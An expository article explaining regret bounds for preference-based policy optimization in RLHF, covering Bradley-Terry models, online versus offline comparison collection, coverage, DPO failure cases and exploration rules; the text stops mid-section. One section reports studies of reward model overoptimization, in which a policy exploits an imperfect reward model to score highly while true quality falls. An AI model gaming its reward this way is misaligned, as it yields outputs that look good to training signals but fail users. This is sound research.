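# Collecting Preference Data Online with Guided Exploration, and Regret Bounds for Sequence-Level and Token-Level Reward Models

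## Comparisons, reward models and regret

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on comparisons. A person, or another language model in their place, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A developer uses many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that scores each response, and then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Some developers gather all the comparisons before training starts. Others gather them in rounds, using responses from the model as it changes, and must decide which responses the annotators should compare in each round. Researchers who propose a rule for that decision often support it with a regret bound, which limits the total amount by which successive versions of the model fall short of the best one available.

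*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2025) proposes an algorithm of this kind, preference-based policy optimization (PbPO), and proves regret bounds for sequence-level and token-level reward models. To understand the bounds, a reader needs to know what the annotators compare, what form the reward models take, and which shortfalls are added up to give the regret.

### Prompts, responses and policies

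A prompt x is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The language model writes a response y of up to H tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The resulting map from prompts to probabilities over responses is called a policy, written π.

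*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes the same process in reinforcement learning terms. The prompt is the first state, each token is an action, and each later state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The finished response is a trajectory. Only the prompt and the choice of tokens are random, because adding a given token to a given text has only one outcome.

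A preference pair consists of two responses y⁰ and y¹ to one prompt, with a label o that equals 1 if the annotator preferred y⁰ and 0 otherwise. The theory assumes that an unobserved true reward function r⋆ underlies the labels. The value of a policy π, written J(π, r⋆), is the average true reward of its responses to random prompts.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from labels to rewards, one needs an assumption about how annotators choose. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

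P(y⁰ preferred to y¹) = σ(r⋆(x, y⁰) − r⋆(x, y¹)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the logistic function. If the two responses have equal rewards, the probability that the annotator prefers y⁰ is 0.5. If the reward of y⁰ is higher by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so an annotator who follows the model still picks the worse response about 27% of the time. A difference of 2 gives a probability of about 0.88, and a difference of 4 gives about 0.98.

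Developers usually fit a reward model to a set of preference pairs by maximum likelihood. Each candidate model assigns a probability to every label the annotators gave. The developers add the logarithms of these probabilities and keep the candidate with the highest sum.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that, under this formula, comparisons identify rewards only up to a shift that may differ from prompt to prompt. For example, adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no preference probability. The shift does not affect regret, because it raises the value of every policy equally and so cancels when one policy's value is subtracted from another's.

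Large reward differences are harder to estimate from preferences because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 moves the preference probability by 23 percentage points, while raising it from 4 to 5 moves it by about one. Labels on two responses of very unequal quality therefore carry little information about how unequal they are. The theorems include this effect through a constant κ, an upper bound on 1/σ′(z), the reciprocal of the curve's slope, over all reward differences z that can occur. An error in a preference probability can produce an error in the reward difference at most κ times as large. The smallest valid κ is about 5 if rewards differ by at most 1, and about 57 if they can differ by up to 4 (own calculation from the formula).

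The model may also misdescribe people's preferences. It assigns each response a single number, so an annotator who follows it cannot, on balance, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a survey by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), notes that real preferences may contain such cycles. When they do, no reward function reproduces them, and the r⋆ that the theorems assume does not exist.

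### Two linear reward models

Jia's theorems cover reward models that are linear, meaning that the score is a weighted sum of numerical features.

The sequence-level reward model gives one score to the whole response. A fixed function φ turns the prompt and response into a feature vector of d numbers, and the reward is the inner product of this vector with a parameter vector θ of d weights, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). The feature vector has length at most 1 and the parameter vector has length at most B, so a reward lies between −B and B, and two rewards differ by at most 2B. The linear form matches Jia's experiments, where the reward model is a linear layer on top of a frozen language model that supplies the features. The more important assumption is realizability, which requires that some θ⋆ of length at most B reproduce the true reward exactly for every prompt and response.

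Under this reward model, writing a response amounts to a single choice from an enormous set of possible responses, rather than a series of token choices. Statisticians call such a one-step problem a bandit, after the slot machine.

The token-level reward model scores each token in its context and adds up the scores. There is one parameter vector θₕ for each position h, again with d weights and length at most B, and the response's reward is

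r = θ₁ · φ(s₁, a₁) + θ₂ · φ(s₂, a₂) + … + θ_H · φ(s_H, a_H),

where sₕ is the text before position h and aₕ is the token written there. The model has dH weights in all. With 1,000 features and responses of 200 tokens, that is 200,000 weights against 1,000 for the sequence-level model. The range of possible rewards widens as well, to between −BH and BH.

"Token-level" describes the reward model, not the annotators' task. In both of Jia's settings, the annotator reads two complete responses and gives one label, whose probability depends on the difference between the responses' total rewards. Xie and colleagues also apply the Bradley-Terry formula to whole responses, although they treat text generation as a token-by-token process.

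Suppose the tokens of one three-token response score 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, and those of another score 0.3, −0.4 and −0.1. The sums are 0.8 and −0.2, so the difference is 1 and the first response wins with probability 0.73. A second reward model could assign 0.8 to the first token of the first response, −0.2 to the last token of the other, and zero to the rest, and it would predict the same probability. More labels on this pair cannot distinguish the two models. That requires comparisons between other responses, in which the same features appear in different combinations. A token-level model has H times as many weights to estimate, but each comparison provides no more information.

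### Regret

Let an episode be one round of collecting comparisons and updating the policy, and let πᵏ be the policy that comes out of episode k. Let π⋆ be the policy with the highest true value among all those the learner may choose from. After K episodes,

Regret(K) = the sum, over k = 1, …, K, of J(π⋆, r⋆) − J(πᵏ, r⋆).

Suppose the best policy has a value of 1.0 and four episodes produce policies with values of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the regret is their sum, 1.3.

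No gap can be negative, because π⋆ is the best policy by definition. Regret therefore never goes down, and a good policy in a late episode cannot offset a bad one in an early episode. The important thing is how fast regret grows. A learner stuck at 0.4 adds 0.6 in every episode, so its regret after K episodes is 0.6K and its average gap stays at 0.6. If a theorem limits regret to C√K for some constant C, the average gap is at most C√K / K = C/√K, which shrinks towards zero. Take C = 2. After 100 episodes, the regret is at most 20 and the average gap at most 0.2. After 10,000 episodes, the regret may have reached 200, but the average gap is at most 0.02. Chen and colleagues mention the standard name for an algorithm whose average gap vanishes, "no-regret", which is slightly misleading because the regret itself may keep rising.

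To push the average gap below a target ε, the learner needs about C²/ε² episodes, so halving the gap takes four times as many. In the theoretical version of PbPO, each episode uses exactly one label, so K is also the number of labels. The constant C matters as much as the square root, because it depends on the number of features, the limit B, the factor κ and, for token-level models, the response length.

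All of this is a calculation on paper. Regret depends on r⋆, so a developer cannot read it off a training run.

### What "with probability at least 1 − δ" adds

An algorithm's regret varies between runs because the prompts, the sampled responses and the annotators' choices all involve chance. Busa-Fekete and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bound on such a quantity. An expected bound limits the average regret over repeated runs, but doesn't limit how much single runs vary around that average. A high-probability bound limits the regret of a single run, and fails with at most a small stated probability δ.

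A smaller δ requires a larger limit, though usually not by much. Jia's bound for the sequence-level model contains the factor log(BK/δ). With B = 1 and K = 10,000, reducing δ fiftyfold from 0.05 to 0.001 raises this factor by roughly a third, from about 12.2 to about 16.1 (own calculation). His theorems hold with probability at least 1 − 3δ, because the proof combines several events that can each fail. Keeping the chance of failure to at most 5% therefore requires a δ of about 0.017.

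The theorem does not bound the regret of the unlucky runs. With a sequence-level reward model, however, no gap exceeds 2B, which gives a crude bound of 2BK on the regret of any run. Setting δ = 1/K then keeps the unlucky runs' contribution to the expected regret below 6B, however long training lasts. This adapts an argument that Busa-Fekete and colleagues give for algorithms that first search for the best option and then commit to it.

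The probability δ accounts only for bad luck in sampling. If annotators do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, or if the true reward is not linear in the chosen features, the theorem does not apply, however small δ is.

### Why the last policy may still be bad

If the order in the example is reversed, so that the four policies are worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the regret is still 1.3, but the last policy is now the worst. Regret is a sum and does not depend on the order of its terms, so a bound on regret cannot by itself guarantee that the final policy is good. A bound that holds with high probability has the same limitation, because it still limits only the sum. With the earlier limit of 200 over 10,000 episodes, a final policy with a gap of 1.0 would account for only 0.5% of the limit.

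Jia's corollaries guarantee that, with enough comparisons, some episode k₀ yields a policy within ε of the best. They do not identify k₀, and the theoretical algorithm returns the whole sequence of policies.

Chen and colleagues work through a standard way to get a single policy from a regret bound, which is to draw one of the K policies uniformly at random. The drawn policy's expected gap equals the average gap. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity exceeds ten times its mean with probability at most a tenth, so if the average gap is 0.02, the drawn policy has a gap of at most 0.2 with probability at least 90%. This guarantee worsens in proportion to 1/δ, much faster than the logarithm above. Xie and colleagues instead aim from the start for a single policy within ε of the best, on a reward that also includes a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

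### Which responses the regret counts

In ordinary online reinforcement learning, regret measures the shortfall of the same policy that gathers the data. Exploring bad actions therefore adds to the regret, and the difficulty is to learn about untried actions without taking too many bad ones.

The same holds in the older theory of dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two options ("arms"), sees which one wins, and tries to find the best. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) traces the setting to work by Yue and Joachims in 2009, with early uses in information retrieval and the ranking of search results. In the classical definition, as given by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, the regret of each round is the average shortfall of the two arms compared. It is zero only when the learner compares the best arm with itself, which provides no information. A stricter version, strong regret,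 uses the larger of the two shortfalls, and a milder one, weak regret, uses the smaller. *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) uses binary versions, in which weak regret is zero if at least one of the two arms is the best, and strong regret is zero only if both are.

In each PbPO episode, the annotator compares a response from a reference policy, which is the policy learned in the previous episode, with one from an enhancer policy, which the algorithm picks because its responses should be informative. Jia's regret counts only the gap between the best policy and the policy learned afterwards, so neither compared response contributes to it. Suppose that in one episode the best policy is worth 1.0, the enhancer policy 0.2, the reference policy 0.8 and the newly learned policy 0.9. The definitions of regret then give very different values. This example is my own and converts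 shortfalls to rewards, since dueling-bandit papers often measure them in preference probabilities.

| Definition | What enters the sum | Cost of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| PbPO | Gap of the learned policy | 0.1 |
| Weak regret | Smaller gap of the compared pair | 0.2 |
| Classical dueling regret | Average gap of the compared pair | 0.5 |
| Strong regret | Larger gap of the compared pair | 0.8 |

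The definition of regret can change how fast the total grows as well as its size. Chen and Frazier's algorithm has an expected weak regret of order N² for N arms, or N log N if the arms form a strict ranking, regardless of the number of rounds. Two √K bounds that use different definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

For PbPO, the omission mainly concerns the enhancer policy. Each episode's reference policy is the policy learned in the previous episode, so the regret already includes its gaps, shifted by one episode, except for the initial policy's gap. The definition of regret does not limit how poor the enhancer policy's responses can be.

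Whether this matters depends on who reads the responses. A paid annotator, or a language model that supplies the labels, costs about the same for a bad response as for a good one, so the sensible measure of expense is the number of comparisons, K. If the comparisons come from users of a live product, poor exploratory responses give those users worse answers, and a developer would need one of the dueling-bandit definitions of regret to account for that.

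## Collecting comparisons during training instead of before it

In the offline procedure, a developer samples two responses for each prompt in a collection from a starting model, usually one already fine-tuned on example answers. Annotators label all the pairs before the developer fits the reward model and trains the policy. Nobody labels the responses that the policy generates during this training.

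The training objective usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, here written π₀. Xie and colleagues define the penalized value of a policy as

J_β(π) = J(π, r) − β · KL(π, π₀),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over responses y sampled from π. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and a small β lets the policy move far from the starting model.

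Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges the last two steps. The policy that maximizes J_β satisfies

β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) = r(x, y) − V(x),

where V(x) depends only on the prompt. The left-hand side therefore acts as a reward model, up to a shift for each prompt that comparisons cannot detect anyway. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the labels by minimizing the sum, over all pairs, of

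−log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))),

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other one.

### The online loop

The online procedure repeats these steps with responses from the model as it changes. In each episode, the developer

1. draws new prompts,
2. samples two responses to each prompt from the current policy,
3. asks the annotators for labels,
4. adds the labelled pairs to those from earlier episodes,
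5. refits the reward model to the enlarged dataset, and
6. updates the policy, which then writes the responses for the next episode.

DPO combines steps 5 and 6 into one. Xie and colleagues call this basic loop passive exploration because it samples from the current policy without any rule favouring unusual or uncertain responses.

The number of pairs per episode varies widely. Xie and colleagues describe online DPO as recomputing the policy after every pair, which the theoretical version of PbPO also does. Iterative DPO samples a large batch of pairs from each policy and makes only a few updates. In their experiments on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Xie and colleagues ran three episodes, each with its own set of about 20,000 prompts.

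Developers prefer batches mainly because updates are expensive. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* that frequent updates require annotators to be available throughout training and the developer to keep retraining and redeploying a large model. More frequent refitting also takes more computation. Suppose a developer collects 60,000 labeled pairs in total and, after each episode, makes one pass over all the data collected so far. With three episodes of 20,000 pairs, the training run processes 20,000 + 40,000 + 60,000 = 120,000 pairs. With one pair per episode, it processes about 1.8 billion (own calculation). Most of those refits would barely change the policy, since a single label carries little information.

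The disadvantage of a batch is that all its pairs come from the same policy, so the first labels cannot influence which responses the annotators see later in the batch. Xie and colleagues state that their algorithm's guarantees still hold with fewer, larger batches.

### Coverage

Offline training can succeed only if the dataset says enough about the responses that a good policy would give. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this requirement into a number. For a candidate reward model r, let e(y⁰, y¹) be its error on a pair of responses, meaning the true reward difference minus the difference that r predicts. The coverage coefficient C is the largest value, over all candidate reward models, of

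(average of e when y⁰ comes from the target policy and y¹ from the reference policy) / (root mean square of e over pairs like those in the dataset),

or zero if this ratio is never positive. The target policy is the one that the learner hopes to match, possibly the best policy π⋆. For the reference policy, Zhan and colleagues recommend whichever policy wrote one of the two responses in each pair of the dataset. The numerator measures errors that distort the value of the target policy, and the denominator measures errors that the labels can expose. If C is large, some reward model fits the dataset well and still misjudges the target policy badly.

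Their algorithm is pessimistic, judging each policy by the least favourable reward model that the data allow. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy falls short of the target policy by at most

C κ √(c · log(𝒩/δ) / N),

where N is the number of comparisons, c is a constant, and 𝒩 counts the reward models in the class that differ noticeably from one another. For a linear sequence-level model, log 𝒩 is roughly d, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of comparisons needed for a gap of ε is then about C²κ²d/ε².

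The bound requires the dataset to cover only the target policy, not every policy the learner might consider. If the target is the reference policy, C is zero, so the learned policy is at least as good as the reference policy, which generated one side of the comparison data.

Zhan and colleagues also restate a bound by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao for linear rewards, in which coverage has a more concrete form. Let v be the average feature difference between the target policy's responses and the reference policy's, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the feature differences in the dataset. Here Σ is an average over pairs instead of a running sum. The squared coverage coefficient is v · Σ⁻¹v.

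Suppose responses have two features, accuracy and clarity. The two responses differ by 1 in accuracy alone in 99% of the pairs, and by 1 in clarity alone in the other 1%. Σ then has 0.99 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a target policy that beats the reference policy by 1 in accuracy alone, C² is 1/0.99, or about 1. For a policy that beats it by 1 in clarity alone, C² is 1/0.01 = 100, so reaching the same gap takes about 100 times as many comparisons (own example).

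If no pair differs in clarity, C is infinite. Two reward models that differ only in the weight they give clarity then assign the same probability to every label in the dataset. The developer can't find out which model is right by training longer or using a better optimizer, and needs new comparisons.

A better offline algorithm would not remove this dependence. Zhan and colleagues consider the ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the policy that generated one side of the dataset, and take the largest such ratio over all responses. They prove that for any limit L > 1 on this largest ratio, there are problems within the limit in which every learner has an expected gap of at least the order of the smaller of L − 1 and √((L − 1)/N).

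This ratio can grow very quickly with the length of a response, because the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the best policy gives each token of a 200-token response 1.1 times the probability that the data-generating policy gives it, the ratio for the whole response is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million (own calculation). C may be far smaller than the ratio suggests if the reward model has few features, because very different responses can share the same features.

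Online collection avoids the problem by changing the dataset during training. If training makes some kind of response more common, the next episode's pairs include such responses, and the annotators' labels correct the reward model on them.

### When the policy never samples the good response

A response can enter the dataset only if the policy sometimes generates it. Xie and colleagues use this to prove that passive exploration can fail for an extremely long time, even though every pair is newly sampled.

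The example has one prompt and two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and an ordinary one with reward 0.5. The starting model gives the good response a small probability ε, which the proof takes to be at least e^(−1/(8β)). The learner chooses between only two policies, the starting model and the policy that maximizes J_β.

Online DPO begins by sampling two responses from the starting model. With probability (1 − ε)², which is at least 1 − 2ε, both are the ordinary response, and the annotator compares it with itself. The two log ratios in the DPO loss then cancel, so the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2 for both policies, whatever label the annotator gives. The proof assumes that this tie is broken in favour of the starting model, so the next episode begins with the same model.

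The probability that this goes on for T episodes is at least (1 − 2ε)^T, which is still about 37% when T reaches 1/(2ε). In each of these episodes, the policy falls short of the best one by at least 1/8 in penalized value. This is because a policy that always writes the good response gains (1 − ε)/2 in expected reward over the starting model, which is at least 1/4 when ε is at most 1/2, and its penalty, β log(1/ε), is at most 1/8. Regret in the penalized value therefore grows at least linearly over these episodes, which a √K bound is supposed to rule out.

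The table gives the numbers for ε = e^(−1/(8β)) (own calculation from the formula).

| β | Probability of the good response (ε) | Episodes after which online DPO may still have learned nothing (1/(2ε)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.082 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.0019 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000037 | about 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 0.000000000014 | about 36 billion |

A small β does not cause the failure by itself, because the proof also picks a worse starting model for each smaller β. For a fixed starting model, the expected wait depends on ε, and lowering β does not lengthen it. A small β makes the missed response worth having, because the policy could move to it with little penalty.

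The example is also easy to solve with the right comparisons. The annotator prefers the good response to the ordinary one with probability σ(0.5), or about 0.62. If a developer collected 100 labels on pairs containing both responses, the majority would favour the good one about 99% of the time (own calculation). The outcome also depends on how the learner breaks ties. A learner that switched to the other policy whenever the data could not separate the two would sample the good response almost at once. Deliberately choosing a response because it is untried and might be good is a simple form of optimism.

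Larger batches do not help, since the same argument applies to Iterative DPO and offline DPO. Xie and colleagues distinguish this failure from the lack of samples from the current policy, which several experiments from 2023 and 2024 had suggested makes offline DPO do worse than reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Such samples keep the data up to date but still leave out responses that the current policy almost never produces.

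They add that sampling both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration when β is small, even if the starting model has good coverage. The source of the second response therefore matters, and PbPO samples it from the enhancer policy. The proposition doesn't establish how often real language models give excellent responses such tiny probabilities, which is an empirical question.

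### Fresh data and overoptimization

The clearest recent evidence on repeated collection comes from a simulation in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). They replaced the human annotators with a seven-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model and treated as the truth. This let them measure the true value of every policy, which a developer with human annotators cannot do.

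Their policy was a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions from the AlpacaFarm benchmark, trained a reward model, and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They set β to only 0.0001, so the policy could move very far from the starting model.

The study concerns reward model overoptimization, in which a policy trained against an imperfect reward model eventually produces responses that the model overrates. The policy's score under the trained reward model keeps rising while its gold score falls. Overoptimization is closely related to poor coverage, because the overrated responses tend to be unlike those in the dataset.

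One version of the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of fresh data. In each round, Wolf and colleagues trained the reward model only on the newest pairs and restarted the policy from the starting model. The reward models in rounds one and four therefore had the same amount of training data, but round one's data came from the starting model, while round four's came from the policy produced in round three. Round one is the offline procedure. Its policy's gold score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the starting model (the KL divergence above, with natural logarithms). The policy from round four still had a positive gold score at that distance.

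At 200 nats, a typical response is around e²⁰⁰ times as probable under the trained policy as under the starting model, so the original dataset almost certainly did not contain it. The result comes from four random seeds, while the other versions used eight.

Pooling the pairs from all rounds worked better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats. That advantage mixes the effect of having more pairs with the effect of when they were collected, because by the fourth round the pooled reward model had comparisons for 4,000 instructions. A fair test of online against offline collection would also need a reward model trained on pairs from the starting model for 4,000 instructions, and none of the three ways of combining data that Wolf and colleagues tested provides one. Drawing a sample of constant size from all rounds did slightly better than using only the newest pairs but worse than pooling,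 so the number of pairs clearly matters as well as how recent they are.

Overoptimization shrank from round to round. With pooled data, the gap between the trained reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed, mostly in the first three rounds, but a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two rewards and found part of the problem that the average scores had hidden. In every round, the distributions moved apart again at large distances from the starting model, and they did so fastest in the first round.

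Results depended heavily on where each round's policy started. Restarting from the original model every round was the most reliable. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized early and did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round from a mixture of the weights before and after the previous round's training gave steady improvement, but did not catch up with restarting from the original model. Mixing worked better with the larger reward model, but runs that had overoptimized badly still did not recover.

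Theoretical versions of the training loop leave this danger out. In online DPO as Xie and colleagues define it, each new policy exactly minimizes the loss on all data so far, so a bad episode affects later ones only through the pairs it adds to the dataset. In practice, a developer who continues training from the previous weights also keeps what the previous policy learned from a faulty reward model.

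An older experiment used a larger and more realistic model, but its design is less informative. In 2024, Xie and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by Iterative DPO, using labels from a language model. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test the quality of chat responses, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
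| After episode 1 | 23.27 | 19.2 | 77.79 |
| After episode 2 | 23.68 | 20.1 | 72.10 |
| After episode 3 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |

Episode 1 used pairs from the starting model, so it was effectively offline training. Two more episodes raised the chat scores by 4 to 6 points, while the mathematics score fell by almost 5. These were single runs, and Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can change the win rates by 3 to 4 points. The later models had also trained on more prompts and labels, so the gains cannot be attributed to fresh responses alone.

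### Combining an existing dataset with online exploration

Many developers already have a large set of comparisons and would like to use it before paying for new ones. Bose and colleagues' Hybrid Preference Optimization (HPO) combines these existing offline comparisons with new online ones. Each policy update uses all the online pairs collected so far, γ pairs drawn at random from the offline dataset, and a term that encourages exploration. With γ = 0, HPO reduces to the purely online algorithm of Xie and colleagues.

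Apart from factors for the range of rewards and the size of the policy class, Bose and colleagues bound the gap after T online comparisons by the order of

√((1 + γ/T) · S / T),

where S measures how much the learner still has to explore. Offline data reduce S by ruling out reward models in advance, but a larger γ increases the factor in brackets. The dataset does not have to cover the best policy. Comparisons between mediocre responses still help if they pin down weights that also apply to good ones.

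For linear rewards, Bose and colleagues claim a more striking advantage. They prove that in the worst case, a purely offline or purely online learner with n comparisons has a gap of at least order d/√n. For HPO, they state an upper bound of order √(d · d_hyb / T), where d_hyb counts the directions in feature space that the offline dataset barely covers. With 1,000 features and 100 poorly covered directions, d = 1,000 would be replaced by √(1,000 × 100), or about 316, and the learner would need only a tenth as many online comparisons. The upper bound also has a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, this factor is about 7.4 and would cancel the gain in the example (own calculation, ignoring hidden constants).

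A more basic difficulty is that the hybrid bound sets no minimum size for the offline dataset. Suppose the features allow an online learner to cover every direction evenly with T comparisons. The learner could treat those comparisons as an offline dataset and run HPO for another T. For large T, d_hyb would be close to zero, and the gap guaranteed by the hybrid bound would be far smaller than the lower bound permits for 2T online comparisons. The two results therefore appear to conflict (own argument).

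The likely cause is a step in the proof that drops the contribution of every well-covered direction. When γ is about T, each of these directions still contributes at least a constant, so d of them contribute at least on the order of d in total. The general bound with S does not depend on this step, and it supports the more modest claim that old comparisons can replace some of the new ones.

*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar trade-off between offline and online data, but its offline data are recordings of behaviour to imitate rather than comparisons. The algorithm uses n recordings to construct a set of policies that contains the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The radius of this set shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The regret bound for the online stage depends on the size of the set, so more recordings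 reduce the number of preference queries needed later.

Bose and colleagues tested HPO only on a simulated problem with 500 possible responses and linear rewards on 100 features, not on a language model. They gave HPO 500 offline pairs from the starting policy and compared all methods at the same total number of comparisons, including HPO's offline pairs in its total. Offline methods trained on 500 pairs did clearly worse than online methods that had collected the same number. HPO started from those same 500 pairs and achieved smaller gaps than both the offline and the online methods. In this experiment, the offline dataset was too poor to train a good policy by itself but still reduced the number of online comparisons needed.

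## Choosing which responses to compare

In the first half of a PbPO episode, the algorithm chooses an enhancer policy and collects one comparison between that policy's response and the reference policy's. In the second half, it learns a new policy from all the comparisons so far.

### The reference policy and the enhancer policy

Episode k uses πᵏ⁻¹, the policy from episode k − 1, as its reference policy. In the first episode, this is the starting model.

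Next, the algorithm needs a record of what past comparisons have covered. For the pair from episode s, let

zₛ = φ(xₛ, yₛ⁰) − φ(xₛ, yₛ¹)

be the feature difference between the two responses. The covariance matrix is

Σₖ = λI + z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ + … + zₖ₋₁zₖ₋₁ᵀ.

The outer product zzᵀ is a d-by-d table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in z times the j-th. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding λI, where λ is a positive constant, makes the sum invertible even before the comparisons have covered every direction.

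For a candidate policy π, let v(π) be the average of φ(x, y⁰) − φ(x, y¹) over random prompts x, with y⁰ sampled from π and y¹ from the reference policy. The enhancer policy is

π̂ᵏ = the policy π in Π with the largest value of v(π) · Σₖ⁻¹v(π),

where Π is the set of policies the learner may choose from and Σₖ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The maximized quantity, called the score below, is the squared length of v(π) as measured by the inverse covariance matrix. It has the same form as the squared coverage coefficient for linear rewards, except that Σₖ is a sum instead of an average and includes λI. The enhancer is therefore the policy that past comparisons cover worst, relative to the reference policy.

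The algorithm then draws a prompt, samples one response from each policy, asks the annotator for a label and adds the labelled pair to the dataset. The token-level version follows the same steps, but φ concatenates the features of all H tokens, so each feature difference has dH entries.

### An example with two features

Suppose responses have two features, accuracy and clarity, and λ = 1. In each of the first eight comparisons, the two responses differed by 1 in accuracy and had the same clarity, so the feature difference was (1, 0). Each comparison adds 1 to the top-left entry of the matrix, so after all eight the matrix is diag(9, 1), with 9 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score of an expected difference (v₁, v₂) is then v₁²/9 + v₂².

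The table compares three candidate policies. Its last column assumes the algorithm picks the policy that differs only in clarity and samples a pair with exactly the expected difference, which changes the matrix to diag(9, 2).

| Expected difference from the reference policy | Score after eight comparisons | Score after the ninth |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), accuracy only | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| (0.6, 0.8), both | 0.68 | 0.36 |
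| (0, 1), clarity only | 1.00 | 0.50 |

All three differences have length 1, so the scores vary only because of what earlier comparisons covered. The clarity-only policy still has the highest score after the ninth comparison. If the same three candidates remained available, it would keep the highest score until eight comparisons had tested clarity, when all three would score 0.11.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why this score measures uncertainty. Take two reward models whose weight vectors differ by e. Their total squared disagreement over the collected pairs, plus λ times the squared length of e, equals e · Σe. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, their disagreement on a new pair with feature difference z is at most

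√(z · Σ⁻¹z) × √(e · Σe).

If e · Σe = 1 in the example, the reward gaps that the two models assign to a pair of responses can differ by at most 1/3 when the responses differ by 1 in accuracy, but by as much as 1 when they differ by 1 in clarity. Labeling the clarity pair can therefore distinguish reward models that the existing labels cannot.

High scores also become rarer over time. Xiong and colleagues cite a lemma that limits how often high scores can occur, and Jia's regret proof uses a related lemma. With 1,000 features, λ = 1 and feature differences of length at most 1, a new comparison can score above 0.25 at most about 23,000 times, however long training lasts (own calculation from the lemma).

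Setting λ = 1 keeps the example simple, but the proof requires λ to be of order d log(K/δ). With two features, K = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and the unspecified constant set to 1, λ is about 24.4. The three scores after eight comparisons become 0.031, 0.037 and 0.041, so clarity leads only narrowly. A policy that differed by 1.2 in accuracy would now score highest, at 0.044, although with λ = 1 it would score only 0.16 (own calculation). A large λ favours policies that differ a lot from the reference policy, until the number of comparisons in a direction is comparable to λ. With 1,000 features, λ would be around 12,200.

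In the practical version of PbPO, Jia samples 32 pairs from the same enhancer before updating the matrix. If the matrix started at diag(9, 1), 32 clarity comparisons would change it to diag(9, 33) and reduce clarity's score to 0.03, well below the 0.11 for accuracy. Eight comparisons would have been enough to make the two scores equal (own calculation).

### Why the rule is called reward-agnostic

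Jia calls this half of the episode reward-agnostic exploration because the formula uses no reward estimate. It doesn't use the labels either, so if the annotator had given the opposite label in all eight comparisons, the matrix would still be diag(9, 1), and the same reference policy would lead to the same enhancer.

The score also doesn't depend on whether a policy's responses are better or worse than the reference policy's. Replacing v with −v leaves it unchanged, so a policy whose responses are clearer than the reference policy's scores the same as one whose responses are less clear by the same amount. Optimistic methods, by contrast, add a bonus for uncertainty to an estimated reward. PbPO can use a label on a response that earlier labels already suggest is poor, if its features are unusual enough. This doesn't add to the regret bounded in the theorems, because the definition of regret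 leaves out the enhancer's responses.

The labels still influence exploration indirectly, through the reference policy. That policy supplies one response in every comparison, and v(π) measures each candidate's distance from it. Suppose the matrix is the identity and there are two policies, an accurate one with average features (0.8, 0.1) and a clear one with (0.1, 0.8). If the accurate policy is the reference, the clear one scores 0.98 and the accurate one scores zero. If the previous episode's labels favoured clarity and made the clear policy the reference, the accurate one scores 0.98 and the clear one scores zero.

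Comparing each candidate with the reference policy also helps prove the regret bound. The best policy π⋆ is one of the candidates, so its score cannot exceed the enhancer's.

### Differences that cancel

The formula averages feature differences over prompts and responses, then takes the norm of the result, so opposite differences cancel.

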